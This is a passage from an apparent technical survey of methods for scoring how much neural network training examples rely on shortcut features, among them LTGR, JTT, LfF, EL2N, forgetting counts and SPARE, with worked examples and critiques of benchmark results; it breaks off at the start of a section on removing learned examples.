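The gradient at the actual input can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so Integrated Gradients gives $x$ an attribution of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

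Du and colleagues use the probability of the true label as $F$ and a vector of zeros as the baseline for every word, and they replace the integral with a sum over 50 steps. The model represents each word as a vector, so each word receives a vector of contributions, which they reduce to one number by taking its length. An example's explanation is a list of these non-negative numbers, one per word. Taking the length discards the sign, so a word that lowers the probability of the true label can rank as high as one that raises it.

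A word's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, although setting either input to zero would make the output zero. They prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its class that treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions.

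### Building the score

The score has two parts. The first, $u$, is 1 if either of the two words with the largest contributions is in the head of the LMI distribution, and 0 otherwise. The second, $v$, compares the explanation $g_1$ after the first epoch with the explanation $g$ of the final model:

$$v = \begin{cases}\dfrac{g_1 \cdot g}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} & \text{if both checkpoints predict the same label,}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

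The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two explanations give the words the same relative weights. Since networks tend to learn simple, frequent features first, Du and colleagues expect an example solved by a shortcut to keep the same explanation throughout training. If an example's predicted label changes, they treat the example as hard.

They add $u$ and $v$ and rescale the sum to lie between 0 and 1. They don't give the rescaling formula, but the simplest choice is $b = (u+v)/2$.

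Consider an invented MNLI pair: "The museum was closed all day" and "The museum was open and not crowded". The label is contradiction, the core feature is the conflict between "closed" and "open", and "not" is a shortcut. Suppose that after the first epoch "not" has a contribution of 2 and "open" a contribution of 1, with all other words at zero. By the end of training the two values have swapped. If the predicted label is the same both times,

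$$v = \frac{2\times 1 + 1\times 2}{\sqrt5\times\sqrt5} = 0.8.$$

Because "not" is one of the top two words and is in the head, $u = 1$ and $b = 0.9$. A pair with the same $v$ but no head word among its top two words would have $b = 0.4$.

This example also shows a weakness of the formula. The score is still close to its maximum even though the network has shifted most of its weight from the shortcut to a word that matters for the task.

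### Softening the training targets

LTGR trains two models of the same design. The first, the teacher, goes through standard training and assigns a probability $\sigma_j$ to each label $j$. LTGR then softens these probabilities according to the example's score:

$$s_j = \frac{\sigma_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k \sigma_k^{\,1-b}}.$$

With $b = 0$ the probabilities do not change, and with $b = 1$ all labels become equally likely. Suppose the teacher gives the museum pair probabilities of 0.95 for contradiction, 0.04 for neutral and 0.01 for entailment. With $b = 0.9$ they become about 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27. With $b = 0.4$ they become about 0.82, 0.12 and 0.05.

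The second model, the student, learns from the true labels and the softened probabilities together. Its loss on an example is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,H(y, p) + 0.8\,H(s, p),$$

where $p$ is the student's prediction, $y$ is the true label and $H$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for comparing a prediction with a target. This is the same as training on a single target that mixes 20% of the true label with 80% of $s$. For the museum pair, the mixed target gives contradiction a probability of about 0.54 if $b = 0.9$ and 0.86 if $b = 0.4$. Only the student is used for prediction afterwards.

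The softening formula comes from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*. In place of $b$, they use the probability that a deliberately weak model gives to the true label. That model sees only features someone has already identified as shortcuts, such as word overlap between the sentences. Du and colleagues replace this probability with a score that doesn't require training a separate weak model, although $u$ still assumes that shortcuts are single, frequent words.

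### Do the models prefer head words?

In 25.3% of MNLI training examples, the word that contributed most to BERT's prediction was in the head of the distribution. In 51.3%, at least one of the top two words was in the head; these are the examples with $u = 1$. For FEVER, the figures were 10.8% and 26.9%. Du and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on head words.

The percentages can't support this without a baseline for how often a randomly chosen word falls in the head, which Du and colleagues don't report. The head contains 5% of the distinct words, but they include the most common ones, so they make up much more than 5% of the running text. If they made up 40% of the words in a typical pair, 25.3% would be below chance and would mean that the model favors other words.

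Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), a different group, included such a baseline in *Less Learn Shortcut*, a study of Chinese question pairs. They defined a biased word as one that occurs at least three times and has the same label in at least 80% of its occurrences. They measured each word's contribution with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of a sentence. Biased words were among the four largest contributors about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third, well above the rate for random words other than stop words.

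This supports the general claim that models use words tied to a label, but the words involved are quite different. LMI favours frequent words, while the 80% rule favours rare ones. Some words pass the rule by luck. If two labels are equally common, a word that occurs five times has a 37.5% chance of passing even if it is unrelated to both.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues also found that the top word was in the second sentence for 94.6% of contradictions in MNLI, and in the claim for 99.9% of refuted claims in FEVER. They take this as a sign that the models ignore the other sentence. That inference is uncertain because Integrated Gradients can credit one input with an output that depends on both, as in the $\min(x_1,x_2)$ example. Better support comes from a model they trained on FEVER claims alone, which reached 67.2% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for the full model and about 33% for guessing.

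### The ordering experiment

To check that models learn high-scoring examples first, Du and colleagues split the MNLI training set into two equal halves by $b$. They trained BERT for one epoch with the shortcut half first, and again with the hard half first, measuring accuracy and loss on the validation set ten times. With the shortcut half first, validation loss fell and accuracy rose over the first five measurements. When training moved to the hard examples, loss rose and accuracy fell.

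Du and colleagues present these curves as validation of the score, but they used the same score to divide the data. One part of the score, $v$, measures early learning, because an example can have a high $v$ only if the model already predicts its final label after one epoch. The validation set also has the same shortcuts as the training set, so learning a shortcut improves validation accuracy. A split by any measure of example difficulty might produce similar curves.

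The experiment also tests the $u$ part of the score much more than the $v$ part. The sum $u+v$ is at least 1 when $u = 1$ and at most 1 when $u = 0$. Since 51.3% of the examples have $u = 1$, they make up almost all of the shortcut half, and $v$ only determines which few of them fall in the hard half. The curves therefore provide little evidence about whether a stable explanation identifies a shortcut.

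Du, Yan and colleagues' ordering experiment avoids the circularity because they divided the examples by word counts alone. Of 238,766 training pairs, 41.15% contained at least one biased word. They trained BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa with the biased examples first, last or in random order. In all three models, the training loss fell faster on biased examples and rose slightly when there were none left. The experiment is better evidence that word-label correlations are easy to learn, but it doesn't test the shortcut degree.

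### What LTGR improved

The most informative evidence comes from replacing parts of the score and retraining LTGR. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) on the ordinary MNLI validation set, MNLI-hard, and HANS. MNLI-hard contains the examples that a simple model misclassifies when given only the second sentence.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
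| LTGR with $u$ alone | 84.28 | 76.56 | 57.12 |
| LTGR with $v$ alone | 84.35 | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| LTGR with both | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |
| LTGR with shuffled scores | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |

Shuffling gives each example another example's score, so the overall amount of softening stays the same but the scores carry no information about the examples. On MNLI-hard, this reduced accuracy to 1.72 points below standard training, while the correct scores raised it by 1.74 points, so it matters which examples LTGR softens. The result for $v$ alone suggests that comparing explanations over time helps even without the word counts.

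On HANS, accuracy rose by 5.86 points with the correct scores and by 3.11 with shuffled ones, so at most 2.75 points of the improvement depend on which example has which score. Training a student on a teacher's probabilities can help even without shortcut scores. Utama and colleagues found that this alone raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 64.4%, while their full method reached 69.1%.

Utama and colleagues also started from a stronger baseline. Their BERT scored 61.1% on HANS after standard training, which is higher than Du and colleagues' model reached with LTGR. Du and colleagues suggest that their more complex classification head, the part of the network that turns BERT's output into a label, may have made shortcut learning worse. Some of the shortcut learning that LTGR reduces may therefore come from this head, which they chose so that they could produce the explanations.

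Accuracy on MNLI-hard differs by about half a point between using $u$ alone, $v$ alone and both together. Du and colleagues average three runs and don't report the spread, so it is unclear whether combining the parts helps. They also examined the 80/20 weighting in the loss by measuring accuracy on MNLI-hard, the set on which they report their results.

LTGR's main advantage over other methods was that it preserved accuracy on ordinary data. A product of experts, which trains the main model alongside a weak shortcut model so that the main model learns mainly what the weak one can't solve, did about as well on MNLI-hard (77.08%) and HANS (58.57%), but its accuracy on MNLI fell to 82.19%. On FEVER's two Symmetric test sets, LTGR raised accuracy from 54.01% to 57.88% and from 62.40% to 65.03%, and accuracy also rose slightly on the ordinary validation set.

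Du and colleagues also added an artificial shortcut to the data. They put an uncommon quotation mark before the second sentence in 10% of the entailment examples in MNLI, and before the second sentence of every example in a copy of MNLI-hard. A DistilBERT model with standard training labelled every example in that copy as entailment. With LTGR, the model classified 30.45% of the contradictions and 17.53% of the neutral pairs correctly, so it still followed the mark most of the time.

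Du and colleagues could have checked the score directly by comparing $b$ for training examples with and without the planted mark, but they report the accuracy of the retrained model instead. They also show three test pairs with and without the mark. In each case, adding the mark changed the prediction to entailment, with a probability of at least 0.97. This is a small removal test of the model, not of the score.

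### What a stable explanation can mean

The score treats a stable explanation as a sign of a shortcut, but an explanation can also be stable because the model learned a core feature early. If the second sentence in the museum example were "The museum was open", a model might use "open" from the first epoch to the last, which would give the pair a high $v$ without any shortcut. The part $u$ is meant to correct for this, but it can't when the same word is both a shortcut and the reason for the label.

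In one of Du and colleagues' illustrations of shortcut learning, the first sentence says that a factual record provided important context for a legal question, and the second says that the record gave no context. The label is contradiction, and the word "no" creates the contradiction. A model that relies on "no" may be using a shortcut or reading the sentences correctly, and its explanation would look the same either way.

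*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) uses the same similarity measure to argue for the opposite conclusion. It uses cosine similarity to compare Integrated Gradients explanations from chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on images with an added shortcut and another on the original images. The explanations were similar, which the paper presents as evidence that the first model did not depend on the shortcut. The comparison is between models rather than between epochs, but it shows that interpreting similarity requires some knowledge of what the explanations contain.

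The values of $v$ are also hard to interpret on their own. The explanations contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated ones have a positive cosine similarity. If the words' contributions were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the similarity for a long sentence would be about 0.75. An observed value of 0.8 might therefore be little higher than unrelated explanations would give, depending on how the contributions are distributed.

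### What the two checkpoints compare

In Du and colleagues' network, an encoder (BERT or DistilBERT) turns each word into a vector of 768 numbers, and a classification head turns these vectors into a label. The researchers calculated the explanations for the head alone, treating the encoder's output as the input.

By that point, the encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the sentence pair into each word's vector, so a large contribution at the position of "not" may come from "open" or from the first sentence. But $u$ uses the LMI rank of "not", as though the contribution belonged to that word.

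During the first epoch, Du and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed so that the head's random initial weights would not disrupt them. The early checkpoint is therefore a newly trained head on top of an unchanged pretrained encoder. In the remaining five epochs the encoder changes too, so the early and late explanations describe heads that receive different vectors for the same words. $v$ can fall because the encoder has moved information from one position to another, even if the model still uses the same words. It can also stay high while the content of the vectors changes.

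Explaining only the head also weakens one of the reasons for choosing Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanations. But two networks can give identical outputs for every sentence and still split the computation differently between encoder and head, so explanations of their heads can differ.

These details affect how well Integrated Gradients finds shortcut words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial words that determined the label into reviews and online comments, and confirmed that the trained models used them. With the predicted probability and a baseline of zeros, the settings Du and colleagues used, Integrated Gradients ranked the inserted word first in 29%, 59% and 41% of examples on three datasets with BERT. With an LSTM, an older kind of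 recurrent network, it did so in 93%, 78% and 100%.

Neither set of figures applies directly to the shortcut degree. Du and colleagues' head contains an LSTM but takes its input from BERT, and they reduce each word's vector to its length, while Bastings and colleagues add up its entries. When Bastings and colleagues used ordinary gradients with BERT, taking the length found the inserted word in 99% of examples, compared with about 40% for averaging the entries. Testing Du and colleagues' exact configuration on inserted words would show how often $u$ starts from the right word.

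Although the shortcut degree uses a checkpoint from the first epoch, it also requires the final model, so it can only help to train another one. Computing it for MNLI's 392,702 training examples, with 50 steps at each of two checkpoints, takes about 39 million gradient calculations, although each passes only through the small head. The early checkpoint is also fairly late, since validation accuracy in the ordering experiment had already risen within the first half of an epoch. Du and colleagues report that models still learned shortcut examples early when they replaced the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent, but they did not vary the time of the early checkpoint.

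### Related approaches

A year before LTGR, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) presented a way to identify likely shortcut examples without prior knowledge of the shortcut, and combined it with Utama and colleagues' method of softening the targets. In LTGR, Du and colleagues added the use of explanations to choose the examples.

Later work has drawn on their account of shortcut learning more than on their formula. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) cites them and attributes shortcuts to skewed data, model architecture and the order of learning. Bastings and colleagues cite them as an example of using gradients as a stand-in for the true importance of words, and note that such stand-ins have led to conflicting recommendations about which explanation method to use.

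Du, Yan and colleagues also cite them, but their own method uses only word counts to decide how much to reduce each training example's weight. It needs no trained model and avoids the uncertainties of Integrated Gradients, but it measures only whether a shortcut is present, not how much a model relies on it.

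## Scores from early errors, losses and outputs

Du and colleagues' score needs an explanation of every prediction at two checkpoints, but most other methods use only the predictions. They are based on whether the network gets an example wrong, the size of the loss, the network's confidence in the true label, or how the output compares with outputs for other examples in the same class.

With two classes, an example's error, loss and EL2N difficulty score all depend only on $p$, the probability that the network gives to the example's true label. The network makes an error when $p$ is below 0.5, the loss is $-\log p$, and EL2N equals $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. At a single checkpoint, loss, confidence and EL2N therefore give the same ranking of examples from easy to hard. A low $p$ early in training suggests a shortcut-conflicting example, and a high $p$ suggests an aligned one. The methods differ mainly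 in which network produces $p$, when they read it, and where they set the cutoff between the two kinds.

### Errors

The simplest method is that of Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. Their algorithm, JTT, gives a network $T$ epochs of standard training and collects the training examples it misclassifies in an error set $E$. A second network then trains on a dataset that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once. Its loss is

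$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y).$$

Liu and colleagues used $T=60$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=100$ on Waterbirds, and $T=1$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=50$ on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, and from 67.9% to 72.6% on MNLI. Group DRO, which uses the true group labels to minimise the worst group's loss, reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% on the same three datasets.

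Liu and colleagues also report how often each group appears in the error set. Readers can work out roughly which images JTT flagged from the rates for Waterbirds.

| Group | Training images | Flagged images | Share of group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |

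More than half of the flagged images are waterbirds on water, where the background shortcut gives the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the cause. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a briefly trained network tends to predict "landbird". Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Part of JTT's benefit on this dataset therefore comes from giving the rarer class more weight, regardless of background.

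In another test, they replaced each flagged image with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0%. JTT had already flagged nearly all the waterbirds on land, so the swap could change little in that group, but it replaced most of the flagged images in the other groups. The second network needs the right number of images from each group, so a high worst-group accuracy is weak evidence that a method has picked the right individual examples.

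The error set is much less informative on MNLI. The worst group is neutral pairs with a negation word, which make up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set. A briefly trained model gets many sentence pairs wrong for reasons other than the shortcut.

Liu and colleagues also tried updating the error set while the second network trained. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, but 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs. They do not explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the second network soon learns the flagged images, which then drop out of the set and lose their extra weight.

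### Losses

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) train two networks side by side in *Learning from Failure*, pushing one towards the shortcut and the other away from it. Their method, LfF, came a year before JTT and gives each example a continuous weight.

Nam and colleagues based their method on how losses change early in training. They used a ten-class Colored MNIST in which 99% of the images are aligned, meaning they have their digit's usual colour, and the rest are conflicting. The loss on aligned images quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only when the aligned images were nearly learned. When they swapped the roles, making colour the label and the digit the shortcut, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. The network then classified 99.97% of a balanced test set correctly, compared with 50.34% when the digit was the label.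 An early gap in loss therefore appears when the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, and a correlation alone doesn't produce it.

To widen the gap, the first network, $B$, minimises the generalised cross-entropy instead of the usual loss:

$$\text{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

This loss approaches the ordinary loss $-\log p$ as $q$ approaches 0. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^{\,q}$, which gives examples that the network already gets right more relative weight than the ordinary loss does.

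Suppose $q=0.5$, and an aligned example has $p=0.9$ while a conflicting one has $p=0.01$. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the true-class logit has magnitude $1-p$, which is 0.1 for the aligned example and 0.99 for the conflicting one. Multiplying by $\sqrt{p}$ gives 0.095 and 0.099, so the two examples now have nearly equal influence on their true-class logits. Since aligned examples are far more numerous, training does little to move network $B$ away from the shortcut.

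The second network, $D$, trains on the ordinary loss with a weight for each example:

$$W=\frac{\text{loss}_B}{\text{loss}_B+\text{loss}_D}.$$

An image of a gull over the ocean with a loss of 0.05 in $B$ and 0.5 in $D$ gets a weight of $0.05/0.55\approx 0.09$. An image of a gull in the forest with a loss of 3 in $B$ and 1 in $D$ gets a weight of $3/4=0.75$. Every iteration updates both networks on the same small batch, so an example's weight changes throughout training.

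Dividing by the sum of the losses partly corrects for general difficulty. A blurred gull with a loss of 3 in both networks gets a weight of 0.5, although its loss in $B$ is as high as that of the gull in the forest. But an easy picture with a loss of 0.01 in both networks also gets 0.5. This hardly matters during training, because the weight multiplies a loss that is already tiny, but sorting the dataset by $W$ would put the two pictures side by side.

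When 99.5% of the Colored MNIST images were aligned, LfF raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 35.34% to 63.39%, compared with 59.67% for Group DRO. But in Yang and colleagues' comparison on the five-class version, where the correlation was equally strong, LfF had an average accuracy of 25.0% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. The cause isn't clear because the datasets and networks differ in several ways, but the method evidently depends on conditions that Nam and colleagues' first experiments met.

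### Confidence after a small sample

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues limited the amount of data instead of the number of epochs. They trained BERT on a small random sample and used it to score the examples outside that sample.

They first checked that BERT learns a shortcut early. They added an artificial code to 30% of the MNLI examples, and most of these codes matched the label. Within 10,000 training steps, the model's accuracy was 100% on test examples with a matching code and almost zero on those with a misleading code.

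An early checkpoint was still a poor source of scores. After one epoch on 5,000 examples, BERT gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, barely above the one third expected from guessing among three labels. After three epochs on 2,000 examples, it was far more confident and still relied on the code. Utama and colleagues therefore trained on the smaller sample for multiple epochs.

The score is the probability $p$ that this model gives to the correct label. The simplest way to use it is to weight each example by $1-p$, so an example with $p=0.95$ gets a weight of 0.05 and one with $p=0.1$ gets 0.9. Because the model has not trained on the examples it scores, a high $p$ can't result from memorising them. JTT lacks this safeguard, so its first network may memorise a conflicting example within $T$ epochs and fail to flag it.

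Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and number of epochs without group labels. They required an accuracy of 60% to 70% on unseen training examples and a confidence above 0.9 in more than 90% of predictions. The second condition makes the score nearly binary, because more than 90% of examples get a weight either below 0.1, if the confident prediction is correct, or above 0.9, if it is wrong.

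These weights, which don't require knowing the shortcut in advance, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%. Weights from a model built to detect word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests, raised it to 69.2%.

The drawback is that the main model learns less from a large part of the data. To reduce this, Utama and colleagues gradually moved the small model's probabilities closer to equal during training, so that examples with low weights regained some influence. When they made the probabilities fully equal by the end of training on a dataset of question pairs, the main model did no better on the challenge test than a model trained the standard way. It apparently learned the shortcut late in training, once the examples where the shortcut works had regained their normal weight.

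They also repeated the procedure on MNLI with ten random seeds, each with its own sample. Accuracy was between 61% and 65%, except for one model that stayed at chance. The models were 79% to 85% accurate on pairs that can be solved by word overlap and 56% to 59% on the rest. They were 72% to 77% accurate on pairs that can be solved from the second sentence alone and 48% to 50% on the others. The small models thus rely on at least two shortcuts, and $p$ does not distinguish between them. These are group averages, so they don't show whether two of the models would give the same pair a similar score.

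### Difficulty scores from data pruning

Two other scores come from research on how much training data a network needs. Researchers designed them to rank examples by difficulty or importance, and others later used them to look for shortcuts.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed EL2N, short for "error L2 norm":

$$\text{EL2N}_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x)-y\rVert_2.$$

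Here $p_t(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities after $t$ steps, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The expectation is an average over training runs, and Paul and colleagues used ten runs. The score lies between 0 and $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$.

With more than two classes, EL2N depends on how the network divides probability among the wrong classes as well as on $p$. Suppose a network gives the true class of a ten-class problem a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 all goes to one wrong class, the score is $\sqrt{0.36+0.36}\approx 0.85$. If it is spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the score is about 0.63. A misleading shortcut usually points to one class, so EL2N should help to separate examples with such shortcuts from merely unclear ones, although confusion between two similar classes also raises the score.

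Paul and colleagues derived EL2N from the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the network's weights. They showed that leaving an example out of one training step changes the rate at which any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the length of the omitted example's gradient. This gradient is the sum over classes of the error $p_k-y_k$ times the gradient of that class's logit. If the logit gradients are at right angles to each other and about equally long, its length is roughly proportional to the length of the error vector, which is EL2N.

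This makes EL2N a rough upper limit on an example's influence in a single step. An example with a low score can't have much influence then, but one with a high score may also have little, because its gradient can cancel against others. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't indicate whether training on the example would strengthen or weaken a shortcut.

Using EL2N scores from a few epochs into training, Paul and colleagues pruned the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing test accuracy. They originally reported that gradient length was useful even before training began, but a software bug had produced that result, and they corrected it in a later version. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) confirmed their other findings overall. One would not expect a network with random weights to help measure reliance on shortcuts, since it has not yet learned any feature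 of the data.

The forgetting count comes from Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. A forgetting event occurs when a network that classified an example correctly gets it wrong the next time. If $a_i^t$ is 1 when the network classifies example $i$ correctly at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the count is

$$F_i=\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{t}>a_i^{t+1}\}.$$

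Checking every example after every step would take too much computation, so Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it comes up in a training batch. An example with the record wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right has two forgetting events, because it goes from right to wrong twice.

An example that the network never learns would have a count of zero by this formula, the same as the easiest examples, so Toneva and colleagues treat its count as infinite. A gull in the forest still gets a count of zero if the network misclassifies it for twenty epochs, then learns it and never forgets it. A shortcut score should identify such late-learned examples. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the forgetting count and the time the network first learned an example was only 0.56.

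The number of forgetting events can also be too coarse to rank examples. On MNIST, 91.7% of the training images had no forgetting event in any of five runs, compared with 31.3% on CIFAR-10. The events also take time to accumulate. Paul and colleagues cite a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 in which the ranking resembled its final form after about 25 epochs and became stable after 75. By then, a network trained on a standard shortcut benchmark has usually left the phase in which the shortcut dominates.

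Liu and colleagues name a 2019 method by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, which uses forgettable examples against shortcuts, as one of JTT's closest relatives.

### Clusters of outputs

Each of these methods scores an example by how badly the network does on it. Yang and colleagues' SPARE instead looks for separate groups among the network's outputs within a class. According to their theory, these groups should appear early in training. SPARE can therefore separate aligned from conflicting examples even when the network classifies both correctly and JTT would flag neither.

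SPARE works as follows:

1. Train the network in the standard way for one or two epochs.
2. Take the outputs for all examples of one class and divide them into clusters with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of $k$ centres. Repeat for every class.
3. Choose $k$ with the silhouette score. For each example this is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the average distance to its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean compact, well-separated clusters.
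4. Give each example the weight $w_i=1/(\text{size of its cluster})$, and train the final model on batches that draw example $i$ with a probability proportional to $w_i^{\lambda}$.

With $\lambda=1$, each cluster in a class contributes equally. If the clusters for waterbirds matched the true groups, the 56 images on land would together be sampled as often as the 1,057 on water. A larger $\lambda$ favours the smaller cluster. With $\lambda=3$, which Yang and colleagues used on Waterbirds, the images on land would together be sampled about 356 times as often as those on water. Either the actual clusters are much closer in size than the true groups, or the final network rarely trains on images of waterbirds on water.

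Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 if the silhouette score is at least 0.9 and to 2 or 3 otherwise. They say this needs no further tuning, but the rule doesn't specify how to choose between 2 and 3. A Waterbirds class scoring 0.758 got 3, while a CelebA class scoring 0.757 got 2.

The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) in their comparison.

| Training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
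|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| LfF | 0.0 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 34.0 |
| JTT | 74.5 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 83.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO (true group labels) | 78.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 75.2 |

SPARE did best on all four datasets, even against group DRO. On Waterbirds it took 1 hour 16 minutes, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for standard training and over 9 hours for JTT, whose second dataset contains many copied examples. Baseline scores vary between papers, though. Standard training on Waterbirds scored 62.6% in these experiments and 72.6% in Liu and colleagues', a difference larger than the gap between SPARE and JTT.

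Better detection explains only part of SPARE's lead over JTT. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's clusters with JTT's method of copying examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%, 3.1 points above JTT. That difference is smaller than the spread between runs, which was about 3.5 points for both. The remaining 5.4 points of SPARE's lead came from its sampling method.

Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence in CelebA by measuring how closely each method's groups matched the 40 attributes recorded for every face. JTT's groups best matched hair colour, the label, while SPARE's best matched gender, the shortcut. The JTT result is consistent with the makeup of its error set on Waterbirds. SPARE clusters examples separately within each class, so a class can't end up in the small group merely because it is rare.

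On Restricted ImageNet, where SPARE had revealed the link between green leaves and insects, Yang and colleagues labelled the backgrounds of insect and frog images by hand. They measured minority recall, the share of images without their class's shortcut that a method places in the minority group. SPARE scored 92.8% and JTT scored 82.6%. GEORGE, which clusters a network's internal features at the end of training, came second with 85.4%.

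Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a group can have higher recall just by being larger. SPARE's smaller insect cluster contained 7,026 of the 26,000 insect images. But the network had classified 36% of the cluster correctly, and a method that looks only for errors would have missed those images. After retraining with SPARE, accuracy on the minority of frog images rose from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. JTT achieved the same result for frogs, but its accuracy on the minority of insect images fell from 91.7% to 75.0%.

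### Choosing when to read the signal

| Method | What it reads | When | Result for each example | Group labels to choose the moment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Errors | Epoch 60 on Waterbirds, 1 on CelebA | Yes or no | Yes |
| LfF | Losses of two networks | Every iteration | Changing weight from 0 to 1 | No single moment, but labels help to set $q$ |
| Small-sample model | Probability of the true label | After a few epochs on a small sample | Grade from 0 to 1, mostly near the ends | No |
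| EL2N | Error vector, averaged over runs | A few epochs in | Grade from 0 to 1.41 | No rule for shortcuts |
| Forgetting count | Changes from right to wrong | Whole run | Count | No |
| SPARE | Outputs within a class | Epoch 1 or 2 on the benchmarks | Cluster | Yes on the benchmarks |

Comparing these moments in epochs is misleading because, early in training, a feature's contribution grows with the number of steps times the learning rate. JTT's 60 epochs on Waterbirds were about 4,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, a product of 0.045. SPARE's two epochs were about 75 steps at 0.0001, a product of 0.0075. By this rough measure, which ignores other settings such as weight decay, JTT measures its signal six times as late as SPARE, although it trains for thirty times as many epochs first. At the learning rate that Liu and colleagues chose for standard training, JTT's 60 epochs would correspond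 to about 0.6 of an epoch.

Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and the other settings by the final model's worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT and from 78.0% to 44.1% for LfF. Both results are below the 72.6% of standard training, although its settings were also chosen with group labels. With only 119 group-labelled validation images, JTT still reached 86.9%, but with half as many it reached 76.0%.

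SPARE reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. On the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues chose the epoch at which the clusters best matched the groups in labelled validation data. This requires only a briefly trained network, whereas JTT requires a complete second training run for every candidate $T$. On CelebA they also replaced the outputs with the last layer's input features, because this gave the best worst-group accuracy. Restricted ImageNet has no group labels. According to the main text, they inspected a few early epochs visually, but according to the appendix, they chose by average test accuracy.

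Utama and colleagues' rule needs no group labels, but it relies on a guess about how often the shortcut gives the right answer. The rule requires an accuracy of 60% to 70% on unseen examples, which suits MNLI, where simple patterns solve a moderate share of the pairs. On Waterbirds, a model that used only the background would be right 95% of the time, so the rule would reject it.

If a dataset has several shortcuts, the epoch at which errors are collected also determines which of them the score detects. Yang and colleagues measured how far accuracy on UrbanCars fell when the scene or the object beside the car pointed to the wrong label. When JTT used errors from epoch 1, its final network lost 8.1 points with a misleading scene and 13.3 with a misleading object. With errors from epoch 2, the drops were 23.3 points for the scene and 5.3 for the object, so the shortcut the network relied on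 more changed from the object to the scene. SPARE, also at epoch 2, lost 5.3 points for the scene and 3.1 for the object.

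## Grading examples by steering or splitting the training

In standard training, an example's loss depends on both how easy its shortcut is and how hard its core feature is, so a gull in a forest and a blurred gull over the ocean can have the same loss. The order in which a network learns its examples is also an imperfect guide to shortcut reliance, because learning the shortcut early slows the learning of everything else.

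Two methods change the training to make the score easier to interpret. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) removes each example once the network has learned it and ranks the examples by the epoch in which this happens. Fazla and Hashemi train one network to learn the shortcut and another to learn what the shortcut can't explain, and score every example in both.

### Removing learned examples

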